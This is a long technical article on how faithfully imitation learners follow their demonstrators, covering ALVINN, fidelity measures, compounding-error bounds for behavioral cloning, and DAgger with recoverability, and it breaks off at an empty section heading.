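# How Faithfully Imitation Learners Follow Their Demonstrators over Long Rollouts and Repeated Updates

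## Imitation, rollouts and what fidelity means

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behavior. Writing rules for driving a car or grasping a cup is hard, but recording somebody who does it is fairly easy, so engineers train a model to produce the same actions in the same situations. They have used the method for cars, helicopters, robots and game-playing programs, and the first stage of training a language model is formally the same procedure. The person or program that the model copies is the demonstrator, and the learned copy is the imitator. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", although it need not be good at the task.

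Imitation is harder than ordinary prediction, such as labeling photographs, because an imitator's actions affect its later inputs. If a model steering a car turns slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the road from an angle that the demonstrator may never have had. An imitator can therefore predict its demonstrator's actions well on recordings and still behave quite differently once it runs by itself.

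### A car that learns to steer

The standard historical example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University. The original version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), was a small network trained without a human teacher on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the correct curvature for the vehicle's path. On about 90% of new simulated images, the network came within two steps of the right answer on a scale of 45. It also steered a converted van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a meter per second.

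Only a later version of the network learned from human driving. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau trained it while a person drove, with the current camera image as input and the person's current steering direction as the target. After about five minutes of training at roughly 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van alone at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

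The general vocabulary is easy to read off this example. A policy is a rule that gives a probability π(a | s) for each action a in each situation s. In a rollout, the policy picks an action, the world responds with a new situation, the policy picks again, and so on for H steps, where H is the horizon. The resulting sequence of situations and actions is a trajectory. Behavioral cloning means fitting a policy to the demonstrator's recorded trajectories by ordinary supervised learning. When the actions form a finite list, the usual training objective is the log loss:

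loss = − Σ log π(aₕ | sₕ), summed over all recorded steps.

The log loss for a step is 0.105 if the policy gave probability 0.9 to the demonstrator's action, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives squared error as the common choice for continuous actions such as a steering angle. Minimizing squared error is equivalent to minimizing log loss when the policy's probabilities follow a bell curve of fixed width centered on the predicted angle.

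Behavioral cloning is an offline method, so the learner has only the recordings. In interactive learning (often called "online" in papers), the learner acts and the demonstrator supplies the right action for the situations it reaches, as in the DAgger algorithm. The demonstrator must remain available, which can be expensive or impossible. According to *LaWanle* (2026), most further training of driving models that map camera images directly to a path still uses logged situations.

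### Text as a rollout

A language model fits the same description. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the environment simply appends the token to the text. H is the number of tokens. The demonstrator is whatever process wrote the training text, and because any distribution over texts factors into next-token probabilities,

π(a₁ … a_H | prompt) = π(a₁ | prompt) × π(a₂ | prompt, a₁) × … ,

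making the recorded text as probable as possible is the same thing as minimizing the log loss over its tokens. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, accordingly treat next-token prediction as a special case of behavioral cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the same equivalence. It covers pretraining only, since later training on rewards has a different objective.

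Generating text is simpler than driving the car in one way, because nothing in the environment is random or unknown. The feedback loop remains, since the model conditions on text that people wrote during training but on its own output during generation.

### Agreement on recorded situations

Action agreement is the easiest kind of fidelity to measure because it requires no rollouts. It is how often, or how closely, the model's actions match the demonstrator's on recordings the model did not train on.

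A simple calculation shows its weakness. Suppose a car travels at 10 meters per second on a straight road and chooses its direction ten times a second. One imitator's errors alternate between 1 degree to the left and 1 degree to the right, while another always errs by 1 degree to the left. Neither has learned to correct its position in the lane. Their average error is the same, whether absolute or squared. The alternating imitator stays within about 2 centimeters of the demonstrator's line, but the biased one moves 17 centimeters sideways each second, so after ten seconds the middle of the car is over the lane marking.

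Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, recorded 80 hours of driving by an automated demonstrator in the CARLA simulator, trained a varied set of steering networks, and compared each network's prediction error with its success in 25 navigation trials. The correlation was weak, and two networks with identical error could drive very differently. Errors on images from side-facing cameras predicted driving better than errors on the forward view alone. The team also proposed summing signed errors over time, so that alternating mistakes cancel while a steady bias accumulates.

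Planners newer than the 2018 networks still have this problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for recent planners. Two of them, VAD and Hydra-NeXt, have almost the same average distance from the recorded path (0.91 and 0.92) but score 39 and 66 when they drive in simulation. Across seven planners, there was no significant correlation between path distance and driving score. A newer kind of offline score, which checks a planned path for collisions, road departures and progress, ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as their simulated driving did (a rank correlation of 0.90). This is encouraging, but eight planners is a small sample, and such a score no longer measures agreement with a demonstrator. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance system openpilot, longer offline imitation produced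 the lowest path error in its family of variants but also added the most at-fault failures.

Codevilla and colleagues also found that a network with relatively high prediction error may drive well, as one would expect if many of its errors cancel. Low error on recordings is therefore not a requirement in general, although *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient.

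### Closeness of whole runs

A more demanding notion compares entire trajectories. Run the demonstrator many times and the trajectories follow some distribution P. Run the imitator and they follow Q. Whole-run closeness means that P and Q are close, and researchers use three distances for this:

- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. This is the largest difference in probability that P and Q assign to any event.
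- Squared Hellinger distance: Hel²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)). It is not symmetric, so the order matters.

Suppose a run can end in only two ways, staying on the road or leaving it, and the demonstrator leaves with probability 0.01 and the imitator with probability 0.10. Total variation is 0.09. Squared Hellinger distance is 0.049, so Hellinger distance is 0.22. KL divergence is 0.071 with the demonstrator first and 0.144 with the imitator first. These values satisfy an inequality that Foster and colleagues use, TV² ≤ Hel² ≤ 2 TV, which implies that if either total variation or Hellinger distance is close to zero, the other is too. KL divergence with the imitator first can be infinite even when both are small, because it is infinite whenever the imitator might do something to which the demonstrator gives probability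 zero.

KL divergence is directly linked to training. With the demonstrator first, it equals the imitator's expected log loss over a whole demonstrator run minus the log loss of the demonstrator's own probabilities, because the environment's probabilities cancel. Log loss on recordings, summed over a run, is therefore more informative about whole runs than steering error is. An average excess log loss of only 0.001 per step adds up to a divergence of 1 over 1,000 steps, which is large.

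Whole-run closeness can also be too strict. If the demonstrator always steers exactly the same way, the harmless imitator with alternating errors never reproduces any of its trajectories. Total variation is then 1, the maximum, even though the two cars are never more than 2 centimeters apart.

### Equal return on a task

Many papers instead compare how well the imitator and the demonstrator perform the task. They assign a reward to each step, define the return J as the expected sum of rewards over H steps, and study the regret, J(demonstrator) − J(imitator).

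Closeness over whole runs implies nearly equal return. Rohatgi and colleagues state that, for any score between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score is lower than the demonstrator's by at most the Hellinger distance. In the two-outcome example, with 1 point for staying on the road, this bound is 0.22 and the actual loss is 0.09. Equal return does not imply closeness over whole runs. A demonstrator who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time may earn the same return as an imitator that always goes left, while the total variation between them is at least one half. The two notions would coincide only if the returns had to match for every possible score of a trajectory.

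Return is also a misleading measure of fidelity when the imitator outperforms its demonstrator. Suppose a human driver overshoots one turn in ten, and the imitator, having averaged over many recordings, never does. Its regret is negative because it earns a higher return than the driver, but it is an unfaithful copy. That is welcome if the goal is a safe car, but a flaw if the goal is to predict how this driver behaves in traffic. Santana presents behavioral cloning as assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally, but the procedure does not need that assumption, and Foster and colleagues do not make it.

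Another difficulty is that the return depends on who sets the rewards. Wang and colleagues report that Hydra-NeXt scores 66 under one set of rules for simulated driving and 74 under another, mainly because the rules treat slow driving differently.

### Events the demonstrator would almost never cause

For safety, the most important question may be whether the imitator makes disasters more likely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider settings that never restart, such as driving a car that can't be replaced. For an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help, they prove an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time.

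This rare-event criterion differs from small total variation. A total variation of only 0.001 still allows an event's probability to rise from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and that thousandfold increase is what matters if the event is a fatal crash.

The criterion counts against an imitator that never overshoots, even though it causes no accidents, because the theorem covers arbitrary events, including flawless driving. A demonstrator who overshoots one turn in ten has a probability of about 0.00003 of getting through 100 turns without a mistake, while the imitator does so every time. In practice one would probably restrict the criterion to a list of dangerous events, and it would then permit a good deal of harmless infidelity, such as always passing on the left.

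### When the demonstrator is random

Randomness makes infidelity harder to detect. If a driver picks left or right at each fork by a fair coin toss, two independent drives by the same person through ten forks will match only once in 1,024 times on average. The same problem arises in Foster and colleagues' proofs, where a distance based on whether two policies choose the same action at every step is not zero even between a random demonstrator and itself. Measuring fidelity therefore requires comparing probabilities, which a single run does not reveal.

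Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, and each client wants each feature to appear with probability one third, two thirds or one. A client leaves once the record of recommendations favors some other set of probabilities by more than 100 to 1. If a client wants every restaurant to have a Michelin star, one recommendation without a star is enough to make them leave. Otherwise one recommendation can shift the odds by at most 81 to 1, which is not enough on its own to show that someone else has replaced the agent.

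KL divergence indicates how many actions an observer needs to see to tell an imitator from its demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator turns left with probability two thirds and the imitator with probability one third. Each turn the imitator makes then adds 0.23 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds that it is the imitator rather than the demonstrator. Starting from even odds, reaching 100 to 1 takes about 20 turns.

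### Two sources of drift

An imitator can move away from its demonstrator in two ways, and ALVINN was exposed to both.

Drift within a run happens while the weights (the network's learned parameters) stay fixed. A small error leads to an unfamiliar situation, where a larger error is more likely, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of H. Pomerleau warned in 1988 that the network needs examples of recovery as well as of accurate driving, and a person who keeps to the middle of the road provides no examples of recovery. In 1991 he addressed this by shifting each camera image sideways in software to produce 14 extra views, with the steering direction corrected for each. Current systems still drift. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares three driving policies that perform very similarly on recorded data. When one of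 them, UniAD, drives through reconstructed scenes by itself, its error becomes much larger than on the recordings as the prediction horizon grows.

Drift across updates happens when continued training changes the weights. On a straight stretch of road, ALVINN would receive many similar images in a row, and Pomerleau warned that this would make the network "forget" curves and learn to always steer straight ahead. He therefore kept a buffer of 200 road scenes. With every new camera image, he replaced 15 old examples with 15 new ones. He removed the ten on which the network had the lowest error, to keep easy straight road from filling the buffer, and five at random, to keep the driver's occasional steering mistakes from accumulating.

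Drift within a run and drift across updates need different tests. The first test freezes the weights and lengthens the rollout. The second compares the policy's probabilities on a fixed set of situations before and after each update. A small change on the fixed set can still mean a large change in rollouts if it pushes the steering the same way every time.

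## How errors compound over a long rollout

The classic account of drift within a run is a 2010 theorem whose bound grows with H², the square of the run's length. Many researchers read it as proof that plain behavioral cloning scales badly. A 2024 theorem bounds the regret of the same procedure with no dependence on H. Both theorems are correct, but they hold different quantities fixed as runs get longer.

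### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the bound from e, the imitator's error rate on the demonstrator's situations, averaged over the H steps of a run. If the demonstrator is deterministic and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, then

J(demonstrator) − J(imitator) ≤ min(H, eH²).

Until its first wrong action, the imitator is in situations that the demonstrator would also have reached. The chance that the first error comes at step t is therefore at most the error rate at step t on the demonstrator's situations. Adding these rates over all steps gives at most eH for the chance of any error during the run. After an error, the training data provide no guarantee, so in the worst case the imitator loses the reward of the whole run, which is at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most eH times H, or eH².

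An imitator with an average error rate of e over H steps can have an expected loss of eH² steps. For example, an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% error rate at the first step and perfect imitation afterwards. If a wrong first action forfeits the run, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps, which equals eH².

Evenly spread errors do about half as much damage. Imagine a car that earns 1 point for each step on the road, errs with probability e at each step, and never gets back on the road after its first error. An error at step t costs H − t + 1 points, so the expected loss is

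Σ e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹(H − t + 1) = H − (1 − e)(1 − (1 − e)ᴴ)/e.

With e = 0.001, the formula gives these values:

| H | Chance of at least one error | Steps lost if the car never recovers | eH²/2 | Steps lost if the car recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.9 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 500 | 1 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 9,001 | 50,000 | 10 |

Between 10 and 100 steps, the loss grows about 89-fold, close to the 100-fold growth that a quadratic would give. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, it grows only 24-fold. The quadratic form is an approximation for small eH, where most runs contain no error and a second error in the same run is rare. Once eH is around 1, most runs already contain an error, and further errors don't add to the loss because the car is already off the road. The loss then approaches H, so it grows linearly in very long runs,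 but by then the imitator is failing almost all the time.

The last column shows how much the loss depends on the environment. With the same error rate, the loss is only eH if the car recovers immediately. Researchers use the term "recoverability" for the largest loss that one wrong action can cause in a task if the demonstrator takes over right afterwards.

### When no algorithm can beat the quadratic rate

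Ross and Bagnell's bound takes e as given and does not specify how much data is needed to make e small. In their worst-case example, behavioral cloning copies the demonstrator perfectly after a single recording. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed this in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* and studied how the loss depends on the number of recordings n, for any algorithm.

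Suppose there are a finite number |S| of situations, the learner can't exploit any similarity between them, and the demonstrator may follow a different rule at every step. Then for any learner, there is an environment in which the expected loss is at least of order min(H, |S|H²/n), where H is the length of the rollout and n is the number of demonstrations. Behavioral cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, so the quadratic growth in H is due to the setting rather than to cloning.

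In the construction, the environment draws the next situation afresh from a fixed distribution after the demonstrator's action. Any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. One situation is common, and each of the others has probability 1/(n + 1).

Suppose there are ten rare situations, two possible actions and 1,000 recordings of 100 steps. The recordings miss a given rare situation at a given step about 37% of the time. At each step, the imitator therefore has about a 0.0037 chance of meeting a situation for which it has no example at that step. If it guesses, it is wrong half the time, so e is about 0.0018 and the imitator loses about 9 of its 100 steps. A tenfold increase in n cuts e about tenfold, but a longer run gives the imitator more chances to err and increases the number of steps lost to each error.

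Access to the demonstrator during training doesn't help here. A learner that departs from the demonstrator's advice ends up in the dead end, where it learns nothing useful. It learns most by following the advice at every step, but then it collects the same data that recordings would provide.

### What knowledge of the environment adds

A learner can do better if it knows how the environment responds to each action, for instance from an accurate simulator. A driver who has left the road needs this knowledge to get back. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm MIMIC-MD uses it to imitate deterministic demonstrators. The algorithm splits the recordings into two halves and copies the demonstrator exactly in every situation that appears in the first half. From the second half, it estimates how often the demonstrator reaches each situation and takes each action there after passing through a situation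 missing from the first half. It then chooses actions for the remaining situations so that the imitator's frequencies, computed from the known dynamics, match those estimates as closely as possible.

The resulting loss is at most of order |S|H^1.5/n. This improves the rate by a factor of 10 at H = 100 and 100 at H = 10,000. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that the algorithm is computationally efficient and that no method has a better dependence on H in general when there are at least three situations. With only two situations, the loss grows linearly in H, up to logarithmic factors.

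They found that the loss falls further if the learner may assume that the demonstrator is optimal for the true reward. With three situations and a reward only at the end, it falls to order 1/n, up to logarithms, with no other dependence on H. This is of little use for fidelity, because an algorithm that assumes optimality will fill the gaps in its recordings with good actions where a real driver might well have done something worse.

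### A bound without the horizon

Foster and colleagues reached a very different rate without a simulator. They analyzed ordinary behavioral cloning with log loss, for a general set Π of candidate policies. The probability of a whole trajectory under a policy π is

p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … ,

where the factors p belong to the environment. Minus the logarithm of this product is a sum, and the environment's terms in it are the same for every candidate, so they cancel in any comparison. The policy with the lowest summed log loss is therefore the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. In statistical terms, it is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the demonstrator's distribution over whole runs, even though the learner knows nothing about the environment's probabilities.

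A standard argument then bounds this estimate's error. Let P be the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories, Q a candidate's distribution, and d = Σ (√P − √Q)² the squared Hellinger distance between them.

1. For one trajectory from the demonstrator, the average of √(Q/P) is Σ √(PQ) = 1 − d/2.
2. For n independent trajectories the averages multiply, giving (1 − d/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nd/2).
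3. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average m reaches 1 with probability at most m. So the chance that the recordings look at least as probable under the candidate as under the demonstrator is at most exp(−nd/2).
4. There are |Π| candidates, so the chance that any candidate at distance d or more does this is at most |Π| exp(−nd/2).

If the demonstrator's policy is itself in Π, the winning candidate must make the recordings at least as probable as the demonstrator does. Setting the last expression equal to a small failure probability δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

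Hel²(demonstrator, imitator) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The argument treats each complete trajectory as one observation, so the length of a trajectory never enters.

If the demonstrator is deterministic, the squared Hellinger distance also bounds the imitator's expected loss in reward. Let q be the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator's actions at least once during a run. Such runs have probability zero under the demonstrator, so they contribute q to the squared Hellinger distance, which must therefore be at least q. If total reward over a run lies between 0 and R, each run with a departure loses at most R. The expected loss is then at most R times the squared Hellinger distance, a bound of order R log(|Π|/δ)/n.

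Suppose 1,000 bits are enough to specify any candidate policy, so that |Π| = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and log |Π| is about 693. With 100,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the bound on q is 0.014, so at least 98.6% of the imitator's runs contain no departure, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000.

The result is this strong partly because n is the number of whole runs, and longer runs contain more data. If the total number of recorded steps is fixed, doubling H halves n, which puts one factor of H back in the bound.

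### What the bound assumes

The proof depends mainly on realizability, the assumption that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. Without it, the winning candidate may fit the recordings less well than the demonstrator's policy does, and the proof no longer holds. The assumption fails if, for instance, the driver can hear an approaching siren and the imitator has only a camera.

The size of Π can also hide a dependence on the horizon. A neural network that applies the same weights at every step has the same number of candidate policies for short and long runs. (Because network weights vary continuously, the theory replaces |Π| with a count of policies that differ noticeably.) If each step has its own rule, the numbers of candidates multiply, and log |Π| grows in proportion to H. Even with shared weights, Π must be larger if a longer task requires a more complicated policy.

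Finally, R may depend on H. A mathematics problem with one point for a correct final answer has R = 1, however long the solution is. If every step on the road earns a point, R = H. With C for the logarithm of the number of candidate rules at a single step, the deterministic bound has the following order:

| | At most 1 point per run | Up to 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|
| One rule shared by all steps | C/n | CH/n |
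| A separate rule for each step | CH/n | CH²/n |

With |S| unrelated situations, C is |S| times the logarithm of the number of actions, so the bottom right entry matches Rajaraman and colleagues' quadratic rate except for that logarithm. Their lower bound and the horizon-free bound therefore apply to different cells of the table.

In the example with ten rare situations, an imitator that learns a separate rule for each step needs to have seen a rare situation at step 37 to know what to do in it at step 37. If the demonstrator follows one rule throughout, the imitator can learn the right action from an example at any step. The 1,000 recordings contain 100,000 steps, and each rare situation appears about 100 times, so the imitator will almost certainly know every action it needs.

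### Is compounding inherent in cloning?

Ross and Bagnell's theorem holds in every cell of the table, including those where the loss grows only linearly. For example, in a run of 1,000 steps worth one point each, with q kept at 0.014, the imitator loses at most 14 points on average.

If each departure would occur in a different run, the error rate per step is e = 0.000014, and eH² is also 14. The quadratic formula is accurate, but e is tiny because every recording supplied 1,000 examples of the same rule. With the number of recordings fixed, e falls in proportion to 1/H, which cancels one of the two factors of H in eH².

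The mistakes may instead cluster. If 1.4% of runs begin in fog, for example, and the imitator makes a mistake at every step in fog, then e = 0.014 and eH² is 14,000, far more than the 1,000 points available. The quadratic bound is still true but useless here, because its derivation counts each of the 1,000 mistakes in a foggy run as if it could ruin a separate run.

The horizon-free theorem does not rule out compounding errors. Its proof assumes the worst case, in which a single departure from the demonstrator forfeits all the reward of the run, and the bound is still good because few runs contain a departure. An imitator that satisfies the theorem may follow its demonstrator exactly in 986 runs out of 1,000 and fail completely in the other 14.

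How much errors compound thus depends on the environment, which determines whether a mistake can be undone, and on the data, which determine how many runs contain a mistake. Cloning is exposed to both because it doesn't teach recovery. But for a given number of recordings, its loss grows with the square of H only under additional conditions, such as a demonstrator whose rule changes at every step or an imitator that can't represent the rule.

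For deterministic policies, the improvement comes from analyzing whole trajectories together instead of first bounding an average error per step. The choice of loss also contributes little. Log loss is infinite for a deterministic policy that contradicts even one recorded action and zero for any other, so minimizing it selects a policy that matches every recorded action. Minimizing the number of mistakes would select from the same set of policies. Log loss matters more for stochastic policies, because it compares the probabilities they assign to the recorded actions.

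### Random demonstrators

Demonstrators that act randomly are harder to copy. If the imitator does something improbable, that no longer proves it has departed from the demonstrator, so the argument with q fails. Only a weaker relation remains, between return and the Hellinger distance rather than its square. The worst-case regret that Foster and colleagues derive is of order R√(log(|Π|/δ)/n). It still has no separate dependence on H, but halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. In the example with 1,000 bits, a squared distance of 0.014 corresponds to a distance of 0.12, so on a task worth one point the bound on the loss rises from 0.014 to 0.12. The 1/√n term shrinks if the demonstrator's random choices hardly affect its return.

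A simple example shows where the square root comes from. A demonstrator turns left half the time, as if by coin toss, and only left turns earn a point. An imitator that estimates this frequency from 100 recordings will typically be off by 5 percentage points, and one that uses 10,000 recordings will typically be off by half a percentage point.

Rajaraman and colleagues nevertheless prove a loss of order |S|H² log(n)/n for random demonstrators, which falls much faster with n. They average the loss over all the datasets the learner might have received. In the coin example, an imitator that turns left 55% of the time earns more than its demonstrator and one that turns left 45% of the time earns less, so the differences cancel on average even though neither imitator is a faithful copy. The slower rate is the relevant one for anyone who has one dataset and wants one imitator to match its demonstrator.

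### Does interaction help?

The quadratic bound was a major reason for developing methods in which the demonstrator corrects the imitator during training. Foster and colleagues weaken this reason considerably by proving that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method improves on the rate of cloning with log loss, even in very simple environments. When the policy uses the same rules at every step and each step is worth one point, cloning and interactive methods both lose on the order of H/n points in the worst case.

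Some situations arise too rarely for the learner to learn what to do in them. Suppose that one run in n starts at an unfamiliar junction, where a wrong turn loses all H points. About 37% of the time, a set of n runs will contain no such start. Even a learner that can drive and ask questions can't make the junction appear sooner, so it has to guess if the junction comes up later. The expected loss is of order H/n with or without a demonstrator on call.

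This worst-case result compares methods under realizability, meaning the imitator can match the demonstrator exactly. Interaction can still help with particular policy classes, and it may help a great deal when an exact match isn't possible.

### Experiments with longer runs

Foster and colleagues also tested whether regret stays flat as H grows. Their demonstrators were neural networks, and each imitator had the same architecture with newly initialized weights, so realizability held by design. They scaled the rewards to keep the demonstrator's total reward from growing with H, and varied both the horizon and the number of recordings.

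For a given number of recordings, regret depended little on the horizon in both Walker2d, a simulated task in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, and the Atari game Beamrider. These conditions are favorable, but they are the ones the theorem assumes. Under the old reading of the quadratic bound, regret should have grown clearly with the horizon.

For text, the team used Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. A model receives an opening sequence and has to close all the brackets in the right order, so one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The horizon mattered more in this task. Foster and colleagues relate the difference to the policy, which becomes more complex as sequences get longer, so log |Π| doesn't stay constant. This fits the theory, but the bound has "no dependence on H" only when the difficulty of the policy is held fixed, and real tasks often get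 harder as they get longer.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) supports the emphasis on realizability by training imitators that lacked some of the information available to their demonstrators. On simulated walking tasks, regret under behavioral cloning depended strongly on the horizon, even after adjustment for run length and for error in predicting actions. The dependence was weaker with DAgger. Foster and colleagues found little dependence in similar tasks with matched imitators. This suggests that errors compound more because an imitator cannot represent its demonstrator than because it has too few recordings. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, so the evidence is indirect.

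### Later limits on the guarantee

The theorem suits continuous actions poorly, because two deterministic policies that always steer 0.01 degrees apart are already at the maximum Hellinger distance. A guarantee about small steering errors needs a different argument, one that accounts for how the environment magnifies them. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), some dependence on the horizon may be unavoidable with continuous actions, because accuracy on recordings ensures a match only near the demonstrator's own trajectories. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that in the worst case the error can grow as fast as 2ᴴ, much faster than H².

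The guarantee is also about matching the demonstrator who made the recordings, mistakes included. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator who follows a good policy with random slips, and an imitator that must get as much reward as the good policy would without them. Log loss still yields a close copy of the flawed demonstrator, with no dependence on H. But once slips are frequent enough to occur in a typical run, the number of recordings needed to match the clean policy grows exponentially with H, even if the learner knows how often slips happen and what they look like. If the learner can query the same flawed demonstrator in situations the imitator reaches, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially.

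## Correcting the imitator on states it reaches itself

Cloning gives an imitator few examples of what to do after its own mistakes. DAgger (dataset aggregation) collects such examples by letting the imitator act during training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the algorithm and proved that its loss grows only linearly with H in tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

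### The algorithm

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first imitator by cloning.
2. Run the current imitator for H steps, once or several times.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would have done in each situation the imitator reached.
4. Add these situations and answers to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new imitator on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the engineer keeps the imitator that did best in validation, which may not be the last one trained. In an optional version, the demonstrator's action replaces the imitator's with some probability at each step, and this probability shrinks each round. Without these replacements, a weak early imitator may fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

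The data always lag behind, because each new imitator reaches somewhat different situations from the one that collected the labels. Ross and colleagues dealt with this by treating each round as one move in an online learning problem. Let Lᵢ(π) be the training loss of a policy π on the situations that imitator πᵢ reached, with a loss that is never smaller than the rate of disagreement with the demonstrator. In each round, DAgger picks the policy with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds, a rule that researchers call "follow the leader". If the loss is strongly convex (a bowl shape, such as squared error with a penalty on large weights), this rule has "no regret", which means that

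(L₁(π₁) + … + L_N(π_N)) / N ≤ (average loss of the best single policy in hindsight) + γ,

where γ shrinks toward zero roughly as 1/N. By round 100 a new run makes up only about 1% of the data, so the imitator changes little from one round to the next.

Each term on the left is one imitator's loss on the situations it reached itself, and at least one of these losses is no larger than their average. So at least one imitator in the sequence does almost as well in its own rollouts as the best single policy does on the pooled data. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to H to make this gap negligible over a whole run.

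DAgger's guarantee is relative to the best available policy, so if no available policy fits the demonstrator's answers well, DAgger won't find one. The guarantee also assumes a convex loss, which is reasonable for the linear models used in the original experiments but doesn't hold for deep networks.

### Recoverability and the linear bound

A low error rate in the imitator's own rollouts limits the number of mistakes but not their cost. Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward from situation s onward if the next action is a and the demonstrator acts from then on. The recoverability constant is

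μ = the largest value of Q(s, demonstrator's action) − Q(s, a) over all situations, actions and steps.

When each step is worth one point, μ is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake (*Of Moments and Matching*, 2021).

The linear bound follows from handing over control one step later at a time. Let Jₜ be the expected return when the imitator takes the first t actions and the demonstrator takes the rest. Then J₀ is the demonstrator's return, J_H is the imitator's, and

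J₀ − J_H = (J₀ − J₁) + (J₁ − J₂) + … , with H terms in all.

The two runs behind the term Jₜ₋₁ − Jₜ differ only at step t, where the demonstrator acts in one and the imitator in the other. If they choose the same action, the difference is zero, and otherwise it is at most μ. Write e′ for the imitator's error rate in its own rollouts, averaged over the H steps. Adding up the terms gives

J(demonstrator) − J(imitator) ≤ μe′H.

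In the chain example with an error rate of 0.001, if the imitator loses one step per error, then μ = 1 and it loses at most 1 of 1,000 steps. If the demonstrator needs five steps to get back on the road, the limit is 5 steps.

The definition of μ assumes that the demonstrator takes over after a mistake, although in reality the imitator carries on. The bound still holds because e′ includes any errors the imitator makes after the first one. Suppose a car errs once in a thousand steps on the road and doesn't know how to return from the verge, although the demonstrator could return at once. The car loses 368 of 1,000 steps, as in the earlier table. Its error rate is 0.001 in the demonstrator's situations but 0.368 in its own rollouts, so with μ = 1, μe′H is exactly 368. An imitator that has never learned to recover can therefore lose many steps even where recovery is easy for the demonstrator.

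Recoverability matters less when the goal is to agree with the demonstrator rather than to earn reward. Ross and colleagues point out that μ is at most 1 if the only cost is disagreement, since a demonstrator that takes over never disagrees with itself. The expected number of wrong actions is then at most e′H, even in an environment where mistakes are hard to recover from. The trajectories may still differ greatly, because one wrong turn can put the car on another road, where the imitator drives as the demonstrator would.

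A single maximum loss over all wrong actions is crude when actions are continuous. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) lets the permitted loss grow with the size of the deviation, so steering 0.1 degrees off may add much less loss than steering 10 degrees off.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

After a crash, even the demonstrator can't earn any more reward, so a wrong action that causes a crash early in the run loses the reward from nearly all H steps. This puts μ close to H and returns the bound to e′H². Labels from situations after the crash are useless. DAgger may still help if the imitator usually drifts toward the edge of the road for a while before crashing, because the demonstrator can label the states along the way. If a single action leads straight from normal driving to a crash, there are no intermediate states to label.

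Because μ is a maximum, it can also be far too pessimistic. On a mountain road, one sharp turn of the wheel is enough to send the car over the edge, so μ is large even for an imitator that only makes small errors.

The first tests of DAgger were in forgiving environments. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the track floats in space, but the game puts a kart that falls off back in the middle. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller on small camera images and collected one lap per round, about 1,000 labeled images. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human driver's laps were very similar.

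In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player often got stuck right in front of one and had no example of how to get out. The player trained with DAgger covered about 3,000 units in stages around 4,250 units long. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the only output the model received back as input was its guess at the previous letter. Cloning with the correct previous letter as input reached 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger reached 85.5%. Correcting a model on states it reaches itself seems to help most when its own actions change most of its input.

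### What the demonstrator has to do

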